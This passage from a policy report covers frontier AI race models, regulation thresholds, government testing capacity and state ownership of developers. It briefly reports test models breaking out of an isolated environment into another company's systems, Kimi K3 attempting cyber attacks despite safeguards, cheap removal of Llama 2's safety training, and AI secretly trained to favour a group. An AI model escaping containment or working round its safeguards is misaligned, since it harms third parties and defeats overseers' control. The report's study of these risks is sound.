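| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| No capabilities | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and in a five-team race a weak team seldom beats the other four. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues think such cases are too rare to justify splitting teams up, and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

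### The number of firms and the size of the lead

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to a maximum of 1. The number of teams matters only because a larger field tends to have a closer runner-up. With µ at 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the next team. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a government then funds a new team that comes within 0.1 of the leader, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the new team ends up 0.6 behind, nothing changes.

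By this logic, Mistral and the South Korean developers put little pressure on the leaders, because they are too far behind to win. The jointly owned developer that Leicht describes would put much more pressure on the leaders if it reached the frontier, even though it would reduce the number of developers by absorbing firms such as Mistral and Cohere. The American leaders are already so close together that one more close rival might not change much. Chinese developers are some months behind them, though enmity is probably greater between countries than between American firms.

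Real developers know only some things about one another, because they can test a rival's published models but not the ones it still uses only internally. A state-funded developer that works in secret could therefore worry the leaders more than its published models justify.

### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

A new developer may hire engineers and buy chips that existing developers would otherwise have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and it is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

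When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though all of them face an expected loss. A catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method, based on how firms time their investments, and also finds conditions in which they race at an expected loss.

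More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few, some of the extra money goes into safety and the risk falls, but above the critical number the risk rises. A grant to one of two or three developers might therefore make the race safer, while a grant that creates a sixth developer probably would not. Governments can't tell whether the critical number has been passed without knowing what firms expect AGI to be worth and how dangerous it is.

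Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make an exception for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because its caution could encourage private rivals to slow down. The sovereign AI programmes in South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates have mostly aimed at capability or national control, so they don't fit this description well.

### Adding developers with their own chips

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power, as a well-funded national champion might. The race lasts from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all, but a developer that finishes early has a better chance of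 winning a large commercial prize.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total risk over the period by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5 with three developers). The sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three developers, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A common rule chosen for the industry's joint benefit would have a threshold of only 0.25%, because it counts the risk to everyone and one of the developers wins the prize either way.

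| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the figures for three racing developers rather than deriving them from the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half of their computing power on capability. The changes from one row to the next are therefore more informative than the figures in any single row.

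Those changes are also sensitive to the assumptions. If a head start matters half as much, three developers face a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Doubling the length of the race to 36 months changes little. But if the race would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three developers choose the assumed 50%.

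The table also assumes that the industry's total risk at a given speed is the same regardless of the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of risk, developers may slow down as their number grows. In the cases Gan calculated, with one to five developers, total risk still rose with each added developer.

Gan leaves out customers' gains from better models and the harm a catastrophe would do outside the industry, so 69 months isn't a recommended pace. Every developer in the table also starts from the same position, so the table doesn't cover a three-year-old national programme that is two years behind the leaders.

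In the model, if every developer shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese developers come closest to sharing this way, but they still race hard. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods only after using them, which gives them a head start, and they compete with American firms that publish much less.

### When two firms can both pause

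Real firms can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed between 0 and 1 at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

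The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the disaster risk when both firms race:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and no lasting agreement to go at the speed of safety knowledge can hold.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and slowing down together are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, slowing down together is stable, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

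In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but if the leader slows while its rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5% less than if it also raced, so it won't slow alone. Faster safety research makes a joint slowdown easier. With g at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

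In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more careful, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that even the prospect of human extinction may not restrain firms. The results differ partly because firms in the second model compete for a decisive advantage over everyone else, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously and can speed up if a rival does.

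The two approaches also differ on how a close rival affects the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival makes the leader take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may pause until its rival catches up, and then both proceed at a safe speed. The leader gives up less by waiting for a close rival, which suggests that a narrow lead can make a pause easier.

Information about rivals has opposite effects in the two models for a similar reason. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, but a rival that can hide new capabilities for a long time before releasing them can build up a lead that others discover too late. At intermediate levels of risk, a joint slowdown is impossible if this delay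 is too long. Making capabilities public could therefore help developers keep an agreement to slow down, but might make the race worse if they have no agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model has only two firms. With five or six developers, a joint slowdown would probably be harder to maintain, because each would have to monitor all the others and any one of them could undermine it.

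### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' policies give some evidence about whether they behave like this. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a close race. OpenAI has shown no sign of keeping this promise, although Anthropic and Google have both caught up with it at times.

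Later policies allowed a developer to relax its precautions if a rival took fewer. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause, but required OpenAI to announce the change and stay more cautious than the rival.

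Under such clauses, even a follower can affect the leaders' precautions. A developer a year behind may not threaten Anthropic's sales, but it can still pass a danger threshold with weak safeguards. If each rival had a 10% chance of doing so in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 19% with two rivals and 41% with five. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that this worry is realistic, because its safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyber attacks in government tests.

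Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' formula for a known lead, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But a company may not follow its written policy in an emergency, and the old promise may never have been credible.

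Another argument is that a lone pause would achieve little. In Gan's three-developer example, if one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals only cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a rule for all three would bring.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. According to the Indian news agency ANI, the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Any slowdown was to depend on coordination across the industry and between countries.

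This is roughly how Fudenberg and Koh would expect firms to behave. Evaluators barely slow a developer down, and they make it harder for a rival to cheat on a later agreement. Some critics suspect that the leaders want government rules to protect their own profits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests a less cynical reason, which is that common rules would relieve each firm of the pressure to cut safety. The leaders could easily have both motives.

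The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan estimates that, without such a limit, if all three developers raised the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, they would also spend more on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Gan's estimate for the same safety effort with a common rule on speed is 4%.

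### The case for several developers

These models treat safety mainly as a disadvantage in a race. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh some other effects of merging the American developers. They think the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

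A single project would have more money and computing power than any developer has now, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside could train its AI to secretly favour a small group, which might help that group seize power. Customers would also lose out, because competition pushes developers to sell better models sooner and more cheaply.

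The government could try to avoid these problems by, for example, letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models and limiting how the project may use its money. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last, because officials could drop them once the project became powerful. With several developers, competition limits each of them without anyone having to enforce a rule.

Competition could also improve safety. Developers have a reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may choose the safer model if they can tell which one it is.

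The events of 2026 support some of this. Anthropic added new filters after Amazon and other companies warned officials about the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. But Mistral benefits from customers who want fewer safeguards so that they can test their own software. Even when such customers have good reasons, they reward the developer that blocks less.

Hadshar and Davidson are uncertain how a merger would affect the race with China. Combining the American firms' computing power might increase their lead, which would let them slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying harder to steal the American project's models. A single project would have fewer places to defend but would attract more serious attacks.

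*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a drawback of having several firms, even if they all test properly. If one firm refuses to build a profitable product because it would harm society, another can build it instead. Someone who wants the leading developer to have a strong influence on how AI develops therefore has a reason to prefer one firm, or very few. Bostrom takes no side on whether one firm is better than several.

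### One unsafe developer or one safe one

The main reply to Hadshar and Davidson appears in the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the forum version of their essay. One reader compares building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn where some balls are disastrous, so each additional project means more draws, even if nobody is racing. The reader also thinks destroying is easier than protecting, so a safe AI might not be able to make up for an unsafe one that arrives three months later.

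Davidson replied that one responsible developer could improve matters for everybody. It might find and share a reliable way to keep AI under control, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. It could also show that a careful developer can make money, which would leave the others without an excuse for being less careful.

Both arguments get stronger as the number of developers rises. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control and a 40% chance of solving the control problem. With five developers, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 23%, and the chance that at least one solves the problem is 92%. These figures are correct only if the developers' results are independent. In fact, developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together, and adding developers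 changes both chances less.

The reader also doubted that the developer with the solution would share it, because that would give competitors valuable property. The reader said that the developers had mostly published safety research with little direct use in products, and that some had no safety policy at all. Davidson accepted that a company might keep a solution secret. He thought the safe developer would matter more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons of mass destruction. The essay dates from December 2024, so some of those years have passed.

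People's estimates of the danger also affect which side they take. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and say that a higher figure could change their conclusion. Someone who uses Gan's figure of 75% has much more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

Regulation might allow a compromise in which several developers continue but follow the same rules on what they may train and when. One reader said this would still be centralisation, since one authority would make the important decisions. Davidson disagreed, because no project would have sole control of the technology. The compromise requires officials who can check what each developer is doing.

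## How many developers inspectors can reach, and what state backing does to inspection

No authority can inspect every developer near the frontier. Five of these developers are American and most of the others are Chinese. The state-funded followers answer to governments that want them to succeed. Several sets of rules apply to these companies, but some are voluntary commitments that a company can drop.

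### Laws and promises

The European Union's AI Act reaches the most developers. Since August 2025, it has imposed legal duties on anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the developer normally has to test the model for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to the model or order its withdrawal. Since August 2026, it can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nobody knows yet how strict the Commission will be. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

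Three American states have their own laws. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly covers publishing and reporting, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's takes effect in January 2027. Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and those audits start in 2028. China's registration rules are also binding, but the tests in its 2024 standard mostly concern a model's output to the Chinese public, not its hacking ability.

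The other commitments are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risks below those limits. Anthropic signed, but its February 2026 policy on pausing seems hard to reconcile with that promise. The table shows which developers made each promise and which will probably have to undergo an audit in Illinois. A dash means no known commitment.

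| Developer | EU code, August 2025 | Seoul | White House Accord | Outside evaluators in-house | Illinois audit (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Promised | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Promised | Yes |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | – | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Signed | – | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Signed | – | Yes |
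| Alibaba | – | – | – | – | Depends on computing power |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | – | Depends on sales |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | Depends on affiliates' sales |
| Zhipu | – | Signed | – | – | Depends on sales |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | – | – | Depends on sales and computing power |
| LG, SK Telecom | – | – | – | – | Only for much larger models |
| TII (Abu Dhabi) | – | Signed | – | – | Probably never |

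Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the closest followers, have made none of these promises.

The chipmaker Nvidia was the sixth company to sign the White House Accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an external auditor and give the results to a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

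On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the accord, each auditor reports to the company's own board. Illinois requires the company to publish the auditor's report, with trade secrets and security details removed. It also bars the auditor from owning part of the company and bars the company from tying the auditor's pay to the audit's result.

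Outsiders know even less about the federal pre-release review of models, which an executive order set up in June 2026. The review is voluntary, and its rules were confidential. In September a group of campaigners asked the White House to publish the rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Large budgets and small sales

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer has the heavier duties only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same two thresholds. A developer of such a model with revenue below the threshold must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers.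 But the main fines in the Illinois act apply only to large developers.

Revenue is a poor measure of a state-funded developer's size, because the developer can spend billions before it has many customers. The jointly owned developer that Leicht proposes could spend $125 billion in its first year, sell nothing and count as small under Illinois law. The revenue of the governments that own it wouldn't count, because an affiliate has to be a "person" that controls the developer or shares an owner with it, and the Illinois definition of a person seems to cover only nongovernmental bodies. If courts read it that way, a government laboratory such as TII would be exempt whatever it built.

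New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply to universities doing academic research or to Empire AI, a research consortium that the state helps to fund, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Among the Chinese developers, Moonshot would fall below the threshold, with annualized sales of $300 million in June 2026. Alibaba's much larger revenue wouldn't count towards Moonshot's because Alibaba is only a minority shareholder. DeepSeek is harder to classify because neither it nor the hedge fund High-Flyer publishes its figures. High-Flyer's revenue should count because DeepSeek's founder controls both firms.

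The computing threshold probably excludes more of the state-backed developers than the revenue threshold does. SK Telecom's phone service brings in far more than the $500 million revenue threshold each year. But if the chips that trained its A.X K1 model ran at 40% of their rated speed, they did about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the Illinois computing threshold. The 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 would have to run continuously for about ten months to reach 10^26 operations, assuming each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second. At the same rate, the 13,800 chips Mistral is installing near Paris would take about three months, so one of its next models could cross the threshold.

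If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then in two years a developer can match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 1.1 × 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore exempts more capable models every year, not just the weak ones it makes sense to exempt. The developers it exempts are mostly followers.

A threshold based on spending would cover a subsidised developer that spends heavily but has no sales. New York's lawmakers originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. They later switched to revenue, although Skadden still lists the $100 million test as part of the law. The EU has no revenue threshold. The revenue thresholds in the American laws can also miss private start-ups, which can raise billions before they have a product.

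Fines may not deter even a developer that is subject to every duty. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, which is 65,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation.

### How many models inspectors can test

The UK AI Security Institute, probably the most experienced government tester, has more than 100 technical staff. In December 2025 it said it had tested more than 30 advanced models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That would mean about 57 new models a year, nearly four times the institute's past rate. If staffing had to grow in proportion, the institute would need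 nearly 400 technical staff.

This estimate is rough because many of the new models will be variants of one another, software can run many of the tests, and the institute's staff also do research. Models are also getting harder to test. A simple set of questions takes minutes, while a simulated attack on a company's network can use a hundred million tokens per attempt.

Auditors are scarce too. A 2025 draft of California's law included annual audits but delayed them until 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. If ten developers qualify in Illinois, only ten audits a year would be needed, but the people who know enough to do them can usually earn more working for the developers.

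*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal, is more optimistic. It would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. It argues that this is feasible because dangerous capabilities require huge investments, so there are few models to inspect. The proposal is modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and it points out that American airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But 346 people died abroad when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, partly because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself. An understaffed AI regulator would be under the same pressure to delegate.

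Having fewer developers would let inspectors spend more time on each, but it could also make the inspectors weaker. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that a dominant developer would have more reason to care about safety because it wouldn't need to rush. But it would also find it easier to influence regulators in its favor, so they suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. An inspector with several developers can at least compare them and ask why one says a precaution is impossible when another takes it.

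A developer's nationality may matter more than the number of developers. One new American law could cover all five leading American developers. A sixth developer in Seoul or Abu Dhabi would fall under another government, which would have to write its own rules and enforce them on a company it wanted to exist.

### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights (the trained parameters) by 27 July. A week after the release, CAISI (2026) published an assessment by American and British government testers of how well the model could hack.

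In the first test, models attacked 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model scored points for getting further, from crashing the software to running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The second test simulated a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker started with a foothold inside the network and had to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers compared K3 with the strongest American models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

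| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser test, overall score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Ran its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network steps completed on average | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 or 7 |

CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests the agencies could run, so its overall rating for hacking came from the browser test alone and was less certain than the other models' ratings. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route in that its builders had deliberately included. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate K3's success rate on that network precisely. Statistically, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

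Even a 10% success rate would be useful to a criminal, because ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first few attempts, though.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore measures ability and doesn't show which model would help an ordinary criminal most. That could easily be K3 for someone whose requests the American models refuse. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot's release notes had warned users that K3 might make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous.

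The two agencies had no power over Moonshot, so their test was not oversight. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Beijing probably could have stopped the release, but any tests Chinese officials ran of K3's hacking ability are not public.

### Published weights

Publishing the weights removes most of the obstacles to testing. The British institute, AISI, had already run its full set of cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to do the same with K3 once its weights were published. Testers with the weights can run a model on their own machines for as long as they like. The developer can't limit their access, watch what they ask or change the model halfway through. They can also train the model further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. In 2023,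 Simon Lermen and colleagues used this method to undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

Criminals can do the same, and the developer can't take the model back. When the American government wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the company could switch off Fable and Mythos for everybody because they ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Moonshot can't do that with copies of K3 on other people's machines. A dangerous medicine is easier to recall. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, after a poisonous drug had started killing patients, the American drug regulator sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and got back the remaining 234 gallons. The EU's power to order a recall would do little about a file that thousands of people had already copied.

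(K3's size is some protection. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory even after heavy compression. But anyone can rent a server that large.)

An inspector therefore has to act before the weights are public. With K3, the testers had eleven days between the model's release and the planned publication of its weights, and used seven of them to produce a preliminary report. Mistral, TII and most of the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. If state support brings them closer to the frontier, more of the strongest models will be impossible to recall, and only the developer's own government will have much chance to intervene in time.

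### Nuclear regulators that promoted the industry

Governments have previously inspected industries they wanted to succeed, and nuclear power is the best-documented case. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs, to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. Critics soon complained that the commission was putting encouragement ahead of safety. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission's procedures made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. In hearings over the next two years, several of the commission's own experts doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work.

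Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for nuclear safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old commission's promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to METI, the successor of the ministry that ran the VLSI chip project, and METI also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators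 and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew of American measures against such a loss, introduced after the attacks of September 2001, but didn't pass them on to TEPCO. In 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety to a new authority outside METI.

An official duty to promote the nuclear industry was enough to weaken inspection in Japan and the United States, even though the Japanese state didn't own TEPCO in 2011 and private utilities owned most of the American reactors. A government that owned shares would also have a financial motive to promote the industry.

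Several governments now combine these roles in AI. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chooses the developers that get public processors and plans to invest in some of them. It also enforces the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, and funds ETRI, the research institute that includes the national AI safety institute. In China, the internet regulator decides which models the public may use and helped set up a fund that owns shares in six developers of large models. The US Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, holds the government's shares in Intel and houses CAISI. That gives foreign readers some reason to doubt CAISI's test of a Chinese competitor. CAISI's joint report with the British should reduce that doubt, although Britain also funds domestic AI companies.

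These governments may also have other priorities. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 expert workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University, reports that debates about sovereign AI rarely focus on catastrophic risks that countries share. After the June cut-off, foreign governments worried mainly about America's power to switch models off, and much less about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the cut-off. According to the memo, Washington could guarantee access to frontier models in return for safety commitments, but probably few governments would trust the guarantee.

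### France, Mistral and the AI Act

France has already defended a developer, Mistral, in which its state investment bank, Bpifrance, owned shares. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mistral was then seven months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser, argued publicly against strict rules. After negotiators agreed on binding duties, President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

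The final text was fairly favorable to Mistral, because the strictest duties began at 10^25 operations, a level that hardly any model except OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which irritated members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative.

It is hard to say how much Bpifrance's shares influenced France's position, because Germany and Italy took the same position and Macron might have opposed the rules for any promising French company. France did not win the main argument either. Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025, although its chief executive joined dozens of European business leaders that summer in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

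One advantage of the EU's arrangement is that the Commission, not the French government, enforces the rules on Mistral. But the Commission is now less separate from the company than it was, because the Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's 2026 funding round. The Commission therefore regulates a company that EU money indirectly helps to finance.

### What a shareholder can see

The argument for public ownership is that inspectors arrive late and see only what the law entitles them to see. A government director can ask about plans, accidents and internal models long before a release, and with enough votes can replace the managers. An incident in July 2026 supports this view. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment, but the models broke out and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that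 regulators focus too much on model releases and too little on how developers run and contain models. A government director might have asked who had checked that the environment was isolated.

A small stake can bring a board seat. In 2021 a company partly owned by China's state internet fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. But he came from the internet regulator, whose main concern is content, so the seat serves political control more than safety. Most of the AI stakes described so far bring much less influence. The American government took no seat at Intel, and China's national fund owns 0.28% of DeepSeek.

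Governments have also gained access without buying anything. When Anthropic wanted the June order withdrawn, it promised to let officials see its models before release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, using their authority over charities, let OpenAI restructure after it agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt releases. Illinois will require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

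A government shareholder would also lose money if it ordered a developer to delay a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that it owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and that the delay would cut the company's value by 2%. The government would lose $1 billion on paper. If it paid households a dividend from the shares, as officials have discussed for OpenAI, voters would notice the loss. Illinois law would bar an auditor with such a stake from auditing the company.

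Full state ownership has not guaranteed safety. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, designed its reactors and employed its inspectors, so it had access. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers later blamed the 1986 disaster partly on a regulator too weak to resist pressure to keep producing electricity.

Inspection can still work when the state owns the company, if the inspectors don't answer to the officials who manage its shares. The French state owned about 85% of the electricity company EDF in October 2016, when the country's nuclear safety authority told EDF to shut five reactors early to check the steel in their steam generators. Winter was coming and the shutdowns threatened the power supply, but the government couldn't dismiss the authority's commissioners. South Korea's AI safety institute has no such protection, and the ministry that funds its parent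 institute plans to choose, as early as February 2027, which frontier developers to invest in.
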